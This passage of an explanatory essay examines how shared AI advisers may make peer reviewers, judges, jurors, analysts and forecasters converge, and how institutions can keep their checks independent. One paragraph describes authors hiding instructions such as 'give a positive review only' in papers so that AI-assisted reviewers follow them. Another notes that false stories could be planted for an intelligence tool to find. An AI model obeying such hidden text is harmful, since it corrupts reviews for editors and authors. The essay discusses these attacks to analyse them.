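The AI-written reviews also emphasised different criteria. They were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results, and 84% more likely to comment on whether the method would work at a larger scale. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to discuss its relevance. Since GPT-4o sorted the comments into these categories, some of the differences may be due to how it classified them.

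These results show that AI-written reviews differ from human ones on average, but the sample had only one of each per paper, so it can't show whether two AI-written reviews of a paper agree more than two human reviews do. If AI-written reviews tend to overlook the same things, several of them could all miss the same serious weakness in a paper.

Models can disagree strongly about which papers are good. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six models rate the same papers. Their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43, and one model recommended at least a weak acceptance for 7% of the papers, while another did for 99%. Correlations between pairs of models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Reviewers who use different models may therefore disagree because of the models rather than the paper, which is a new source of noise. Reviewers who all use the most generous model would tend to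 accept almost everything, so their agreement would be weak evidence of a paper's quality.

ICLR's decisions followed the human scores more closely than the AI scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which describes a "hivemind effect" in AI reviews, examined 8,015 ICLR papers that had at least one human review and one AI review. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time using human scores, 71% using AI scores and 88% using all the scores together. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap was smaller, with 80% for human scores and 75% for AI scores.

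These decisions are a poor test of which reviews were right. The people who made them had read the reviews, and may have discounted those that sounded like AI. The figure for all the scores together is high partly because the decisions depended on them.

The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy that prohibited AI use and others to a more permissive one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the policy made almost no difference to papers' scores or reviewers' confidence.

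But many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram's detector classed 52% of reviews as human-written under the strict policy and 37% under the permissive one. If AI use raises a reviewer's score by 0.3 points, as the ICLR averages might suggest, a 15-percentage-point difference in use would change the average score by about 0.05. The experiment therefore shows that this ban had little effect on scores, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the reviews that AI wrote. The results for scores and confidence also don't show whether AI made reviewers agree more often.

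*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, which found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. It also cites research on authors who hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, such as "give a positive review only". Hiding instructions is a simple way to compromise a shared adviser without changing the model. A hidden instruction could influence every reviewer who gives the paper to a model, but it would not affect a reviewer who reads the paper herself. Switching to another company's model would help only if that model ignored the instruction.

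### Feedback between users and retrained models

Companies train new models partly on text that people wrote with the help of older ones, so a mistake could pass from people to a model, back to more people and then into the next model. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, which covered the first part of this loop, a classifier exaggerated a human bias and passed it on to its users. A new classifier trained on those users' answers would have had a stronger bias to exaggerate.

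*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that this process can leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In its mathematical model, this happens because people and the AI learn from each other and people trust the AI too much. When people adopt the AI's answer and it then learns from them, their agreement seems to confirm the answer independently, although nobody has found new evidence. In the paper's simulations, diversity begins to fall before the false belief takes hold, so a fall could serve as an early warning.

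The researchers looked for this decline in WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of concepts in the conversations fell around the release of some new versions of the model. The researchers say this partly supports their hypothesis. The decline could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users or people used them for other tasks. The logs don't show whether anyone came to believe something false.

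Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically what retraining would do to writing styles. In their model, each writer has a preferred style, r, and conforms to the assistant's style, q, to a degree λ between 0 and 1. If the assistant never changes, the writer's style gradually settles at

p = (1 − λ)r + λq

Suppose three writers would prefer to hedge 20%, 50% and 80% of their sentences, while the assistant hedges 90%. If each writer moves halfway toward the assistant's rate (λ = 0.5), they hedge 55%, 70% and 85%. The gap between the most and least cautious writers shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30.

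If the company keeps retraining the assistant on what these writers produce, the assistant settles at the average of their preferences, 50%, and they end up at 35%, 50% and 65%, still a gap of 30 points. If the writers all conform equally, retraining changes the style they converge on but not how far they converge. If they conform unequally, those who resist the assistant have more influence on it. If the third writer ignored the assistant and the other two still went halfway, it would settle at 57.5% rather than 50%. A few stubborn writers could therefore shift the norm for everyone else.

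Personalised assistants could preserve more of the differences between writers. If each assistant learned only from its own user, it would come to match her preferred style, so conforming to it wouldn't change her style. When writers share an assistant, each may conform more than is good for the group. A writer gains from sounding clear and fluent, but part of the loss from becoming less distinctive falls on readers.

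This is a theory of style, which Thejaswi and colleagues tested only in simulations. Whether it applies to a panel's judgments is doubtful, because some of their convergence may come from people learning the truth. The model also assumes that writers' preferences never change. The lasting effects that Liu and colleagues found suggest that writers might come to prefer the style they had settled into, in which case the differences would keep shrinking. In the example with three writers, the gap would halve each time their preferences caught up with their habits, and after five rounds it would be less than two points.

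## How officials, analysts and juries use AI advice

Judges, civil servants and intelligence analysts now use AI models at work, mostly to search for material and draft text. Few of them say they ask a model what to decide. But a tool that picks out precedents or summarises a file can still sway a decision, and if every member of a panel uses the same tool, it may sway them all in the same direction.

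### How many officials use AI, and for what

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the US federal courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Of those who replied, about 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so daily or weekly. The most popular tool was the AI research feature of Westlaw, a legal database, which 38% used at least occasionally, followed by ChatGPT at 29%. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to reply.

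The judges mostly used AI to find and read material. About 30% of the judges used it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Of the 110 who answered this question, five said AI helped inform their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

The true figures are probably higher. Fifteen judges who named AI tools they used also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Judges also rely on staff, and about 40% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, while a few did not know. One judge used no AI tools but received findings from a spouse who did. Two federal judges who issued decisions with serious factual errors in 2025 told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used another chatbot in the other.

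Civil servants use AI about as much as other workers do. By the end of 2025, 43% of US public-sector employees used it at least a few times a year, up from 17% in mid-2023, and 21% used it several times a week or more (Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*). Use varies widely between departments. In the British government's 2025 staff survey, 57% of staff at the science and technology department said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with about 22% at the tax and welfare departments (Government Transformation, *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*) and 6.5% in Scotland's courts service (Civil Service World, *People Survey 2025*).

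Surveys of officials rarely ask which stage of a decision AI helped with. In *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found in 31 interviews that civil servants use AI to draft emails, summarise reports and flag compliance issues. Flagging compliance issues is close to a checker's job, and an official who reads only the flagged cases leaves part of the judgment to the model.

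Much of this use happens without the employer's direction. In a union survey of 900 New Zealand public servants, reported by the NZ Herald, 94% said they had started using AI on their own initiative, and only 12% of those using it had received training. An institution whose staff use AI without its direction doesn't know which of its checkers have shared an adviser.

The choice of advisers is also narrow. Among British workers who use AI, 58% use Microsoft's Copilot and 48% use ChatGPT, according to YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*. The poll covered all workers, not just officials. Copilot has run mainly on models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the two products are more alike than they appear.

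Governments narrow the choice of AI adviser further when they buy in bulk. In August 2025, the US General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, arranged for them to have ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for a nominal $1 for a year, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in a trial in late 2024. Axios reported in September 2025 that the US House of Representatives would offer Copilot to as many as 6,000 staff.

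### Judges who share a research tool

If appeals judges use Westlaw's AI as often as the other judges in the survey, and independently of one another, about a third of three-judge panels have at least two members who ever use it, and about one in twenty have at least two who use it weekly or more. These estimates are rough because only six appeals judges replied, and judges who use a tool do not consult it on every case.

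A shared research tool can matter because it determines which precedents a judge reads. Before chatbots, Susan Nevelow Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, ran the same searches in six legal databases and compared the top ten results. About 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and only about 7% appeared in all six, so judges who used different databases would have started from quite different sets of cases. If they all use one AI tool, they may start from the same set, and any precedent the tool misses will be missing from everyone's results.

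Most of the AI errors that courts have caught so far are invented cases, which are easy to detect because anyone can look them up. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that in June 2026 a Georgia appeals court threw out part of a trial judge's ruling in a discrimination case. The judge had signed an order drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer, which cited at least one case that AI had apparently made up. The appeals judges noticed because they checked the order against another source. If the AI had instead misread a real case, and the appeals judges had asked the same AI to summarise it, they might well have repeated the mistake.

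Current guidance on AI deals with each judge's own conduct. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), written for American judges by a group that included several serving judges, stresses that judicial authority belongs to judges, not AI systems. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in 2025, treats AI as potentially useful for summarising text and administrative work but does not recommend it for legal research. It also notes that Copilot is available on judges' official devices, so the judiciary itself gives them all the same adviser.

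A 2025 Italian law allows AI in court work only for preparatory tasks, according to UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI*. A judge in Oristano had left part of a chatbot's reply in his ruling, where the chatbot had offered to word a paragraph in the style of a judgment. The appeal court upheld the ruling because the fragment didn't prove that he had delegated the decision. The losing company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court.

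None of these rules covers whether panel members used the same tool. Three appeal judges could follow every rule, each checking citations and making her own decision, while all relying on the same AI summary of the case.

The US Supreme Court has long had a similar problem with human advisers. Since the 1970s, most justices have pooled their law clerks to review the thousands of petitions asking the Court to hear a case. One clerk writes a memo on each petition, and it goes to every justice in the pool. A few justices have stayed out and had their own clerks review the petitions, so each petition gets a second reading. The pool saves a great deal of work, and keeping a few justices outside it limits the damage from a bad memo with little extra effort.

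### Jurors and the rule against outside research

Jurors in American trials must base their verdict on the evidence admitted in court and the judge's instructions. They may not research the case themselves, because neither side can challenge a source it doesn't know about. In England and Wales, it has been a crime since 2015 for jurors to research their case during the trial.

Jurors were breaking the rule against outside research before chatbots were available. In 2021, a federal judge in New Jersey fined a juror $11,227 for researching a criminal case and telling the other jurors what he had found, which led to a mistrial (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *Juror fined $11,000 for conducting outside research during criminal trial*). In June 2026, a prospective juror in a Georgia murder trial asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others waiting for jury selection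 (Court TV, *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case*, 2026). The judge held the juror in contempt, released the whole group and postponed the trial until November.

In both cases the juror told others. If one juror secretly consults a chatbot, that juror may be misled, but the others' errors remain as independent as before. If the juror repeats the chatbot's answer, the answer also reaches jurors who never asked for it. If one juror in ten consulted a chatbot, a jury of twelve would have a 72% chance of including at least one who did, and a 34% chance of including two or more.

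It is hard to say how often jurors use AI. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) mentions no civil verdict overturned because jurors used AI, but suggests that such use has probably gone undetected. It says a chatbot's confident, well-structured answer about negligence may overlook which state's law applies, or rely on a statute that doesn't exist. A juror would have little reason to doubt it. Courts also struggle to establish what the juror asked, what the chatbot answered and whether the answer affected the verdict. Among other precautions, the article advises lawyers to request a jury instruction that forbids generative AI by name.

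Even if every juror obeys the rule against looking things up, AI can influence all twelve at once through the people who address them. Federal judges are exploring AI for drafting jury instructions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A legal error in those instructions would mislead every juror, and the rule would prevent them from checking it.

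AI advice can also reach juries through expert witnesses. In a lawsuit over a factory explosion in Texas, the plaintiffs claimed that the defence's expert had used ChatGPT to write more than 80% of his report. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, one of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." The plaintiffs' lawyers found the AI use and questioned him about it, which is how the adversarial system is meant to work. That protection is weaker if both sides' experts and lawyers rely on the same model, because they may overlook the same points.

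Courts have begun to restrict some uses of AI advice. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that an American judge banned lawyers from getting real-time answers from AI after catching one doing so at a hearing. A federal judge in Florida, however, told a conference that he had used AI during a hearing to research a question. In England, a rape trial collapsed after the complainant revealed that she had prepared for cross-examination with a chatbot. *How a UK rape trial sparked a warning over AI-generated testimony* (Eastern Eye) reports that the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial but said that courts should firmly discourage witnesses from preparing their evidence with AI, because even an honest witness might come to remember events differently.

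### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence services have their own methods for keeping rival assessments apart. In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best case against the prevailing view. In a Team A/Team B exercise, two groups argue for competing explanations. In analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, an analyst lists the plausible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against every one, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a US government handbook, describes all three.

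These methods vary how analysts reason about the evidence, but they don't help if everyone's evidence comes from the same bad source. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American agencies believed that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Nearly all the information came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. According to the presidential commission that investigated the failure in 2005, the Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost a hundred reports from him. Analysts who read several of those reports could easily have thought they came from different sources that confirmed each other.

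The episode also shows the value of separate expertise. Several agencies thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which had its own centrifuge specialists, correctly judged that the tubes were probably for something else. The majority's view prevailed, but the published estimate recorded the dissent, which gave readers a reason to doubt the conclusion.

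Analysts at every agency could draw on the same AI model. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises open-source material and answers questions about it. If two teams assigned to produce competing analyses both get their background from such a tool, they will argue over conclusions drawn from the same selection of facts. A foreign government could also plant false stories where the tool is likely to find them, without tampering with the model.

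The existing methods aren't a proven safeguard even without AI. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained to use competing hypotheses with untrained analysts, who were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to be consistent with one another and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61%. An institution that relies on averaging has reason to keep its analysts' sources separate.

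### Financial analysts

Financial regulators also worry that firms using similar models will take similar positions and then all try to sell at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make markets move together more. The Bank of England also warned in 2025 that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three biggest outside suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the suppliers named.

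These warnings rest mainly on reasoning about shared models and suppliers, not on a measured change in analysts' forecasts. A 2025 Federal Reserve paper by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee offers some evidence against them. Hansen and Lee had AI models play a laboratory trading game in which people tend to copy one another. The models relied more on their own information than people usually do, and so copied others less. But the game gave each model a private signal, while models that advise real investors draw on much the same news.

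It would be easy to misread a drop in the spread of analysts' forecasts. Suppose N equally accurate analysts forecast a company's earnings. Each one's error has a part that all of them share and a private part. If D is the variance of the forecasts and SE is the squared error of their mean, both averaged over many forecasts, then the private errors contribute D/N to SE, and the rest is shared. The error correlation is

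(SE − D/N) / (SE − D/N + D)

In 1998, Barron, Kim, Lim and Stevens introduced a method for estimating the correlation between analysts' errors from the variance of their forecasts and the squared error of the mean forecast. For example, suppose nine analysts' forecasts have a variance of 4 and their mean has a squared error of 2, both in squared cents per share. Their error correlation is 0.28. If they all start using one AI model and the variance falls to 1 while the squared error of the mean stays at 2, the correlation rises to 0.65. Each analyst is more accurate, but the mean forecast is not. If the squared error of the mean also falls, to 0.5, the correlation stays at 0.28, and both the individual forecasts and the mean are more accurate.

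To tell whether AI caused a change, researchers would also need to know which analysts used it. Analysts had reasons to copy one another long before chatbots. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found in 2000 that young analysts stayed closer to the consensus than older ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts.

### The argument from noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give good reasons to want more convergence, despite its dangers. In a 1974 study they describe, fifty federal judges set sentences for the same hypothetical defendants. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years with no fine to twenty years with a $65,000 fine. A defendant's punishment should not depend on which judge is free that day. If advice from an AI model made the fifty judges agree on, say, eight years, most people would call that an improvement.

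Kahneman and colleagues write that institutions underestimate how much their professionals' judgments differ. At an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Overpricing one customer doesn't make up for underpricing another, because the first goes elsewhere and the company loses money on the second.

The argument also has a mathematical form, which is the diversity prediction theorem rearranged. The squared bias is the group's error, and the squared noise is its predictive diversity:

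average squared error = bias² + noise²

An institution can reduce noise by getting its judges to agree more, even if it doesn't know the right answer. This lowers the total error unless the bias grows.

This is correct for people who decide alone, but not necessarily for people who decide together. Suppose judges' sentences for some offence are 3 months too long on average, with a standard deviation of 12 months. The average squared error is 3² + 12² = 153. A shared adviser halves the standard deviation to 6 months but raises the bias to 5 months, so the average squared error falls to 5² + 6² = 61. The typical error in a sentence falls from about 12 months to 8, so nearly every defendant can expect a more accurate sentence.

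Now suppose nine of these judges decide each sentence together by averaging their independent views. Averaging divides the squared noise by nine but does not change the bias. The advice raises the panel's error from 25 (9 from bias and 16 from noise) to 29 (25 from bias and 4 from noise). Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the advice reduces the error from noise by only 12, while adding 16 from bias.

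Kahneman and colleagues recommend collecting several people's judgments before those people talk to one another, then combining them. They therefore agree with critics of AI homogenization that judgments within a panel should be independent. The two sides differ most over decisions made by one person, where the critics risk defending variation that benefits nobody.

### Sentencing guidelines and risk scores

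American courts have tested shared standards on a large scale. From 1987, federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that gave a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can compare judges' average sentences to see how much a sentence depends on the judge.

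The mandatory sentencing guidelines seem to have reduced the differences between judges. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith estimated in 1999 that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months in 1986–87 (17% of the average sentence) to 3.9 months in 1988–93 (11%). Crystal Yang studied almost 400,000 defendants and found that the differences between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory. She also found that prosecutors' charging decisions were a major source of disparity, so some discretion had moved to prosecutors.

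It is harder to say whether the sentences improved, because nobody can mark a sentence right or wrong. The clearest evidence against uniformity comes from cocaine cases. The guidelines followed a 1986 law that treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most defendants in crack cases were Black. Judges applied the ratio consistently, so it was a success if noise is the only measure. The commission that wrote the guidelines concluded in 1995 that the ratio was too harsh, but Congress rejected the commission's proposal to change it. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that judges could depart from the ratio because they disagreed with it, and in 2010 Congress lowered the ratio to 18 to 1.

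Making decisions more consistent can also discard useful information. In Georgia, a reform abolished parole for certain offenders, which made their time in prison more predictable. *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (Kuziemko, 2013) found that these prisoners then broke more rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and reoffended more. The parole board had been using what it learned about each prisoner, and prisoners had responded to the chance of early release.

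Pretrial risk scores are closer to AI advice. They estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime if released before trial, and the judge then decides. In a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants in New York by up to 25% without jailing more people.

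Results in actual courts have been more modest. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed their bail decisions sharply at first but drifted back towards their old habits. Releases, missed court dates and crime before trial all rose only slightly. The scores also did not make judges behave uniformly. Alex Albright found that judges in whiter counties followed the new default more than judges in counties with more Black residents, and that judges were more likely to override it for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

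Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. An institution that encourages all its checkers to disagree with the AI may therefore add noise, and it gains more by finding out which checkers disagree for good reasons.

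### Uniform rules with independent checks

A shared standard improves decisions if it is roughly right and someone can notice and correct its errors. The sentencing guidelines took a long time to correct, but people could see what was wrong because the commission published the rules, judges who gave sentences outside the range had to state their reasons, and the commission collected those reasons. By default, an AI adviser's advice isn't written down in advance, its supplier can change the model without telling the court, and nobody collects the reasons of people who reject its answers.

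An institution can have both consistency and error correction if it pursues them at different stages. Everyone who makes a first decision could start from the same published rule, or even the same AI advice, so that similar people are treated similarly. Those who review the decisions, such as appeals judges, auditors and second readers, would work without that advice, at least until they had reached a view. The second reader of a tax assessment doesn't need to be consistent with the first, because her job is to find mistakes.

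Suppose the first decision maker always follows an adviser that is right 85% of the time, and a second reader, who is right 70% of the time on her own, objects whenever she disagrees. In a thousand cases, the first decision is wrong in 150. Without the adviser, the second reader objects to 105 of these and to 255 correct decisions. If she follows the same adviser half the time, she objects to about 52 of the mistakes and 128 of the correct decisions. She makes half as many objections, but the share that are justified is still 29%.

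The drawback of independence is that someone has to review the 255 mistaken objections again. This will often be too much work for small decisions that are easy to reverse, where a consistent rule and a simple appeal may be enough. For an irreversible action, catching another 50 mistakes may justify a few hundred unnecessary reviews.

To know whether its checks still work, an institution would have to record more than final verdicts. Most basically, it would need to record which model and version each checker used on each case, since a supplier's update can suddenly change the advice every user gets. It should also record when staff used AI on a checker's behalf, because the survey of federal judges suggests that a judge may not know about it.

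With such a log, the institution could compare checkers who shared a model with checkers who didn't. Suppose two of the nine reviewers each follow an adviser that is right 85% of the time, and do so in half their cases. Both are wrong in about 83 cases out of a thousand if they share an adviser, and in about 51 if they use advisers with unrelated errors. A thousand cases with known answers would probably be enough to detect that difference, but two hundred wouldn't. An institution that handles few such cases would have to pool its records with other institutions or plant test cases.

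The second item is the judgment each checker made before seeing any advice, which lets the institution count the verdicts the adviser changed and check a sample of them.

The third is the rate of dissent. If the share of unanimous verdicts rises from 4% to 20%, as it does when the nine reviewers share an adviser, the change will show up within about a hundred cases. The rise may mean that the reviewers have become more accurate or that they have stopped checking, so the institution would have to examine a sample of unanimous verdicts to find out which. Courts that publish dissenting opinions already have decades of dissent rates to use as a baseline, although judges' dissents also depend on politics, workload and the kinds of case they hear.
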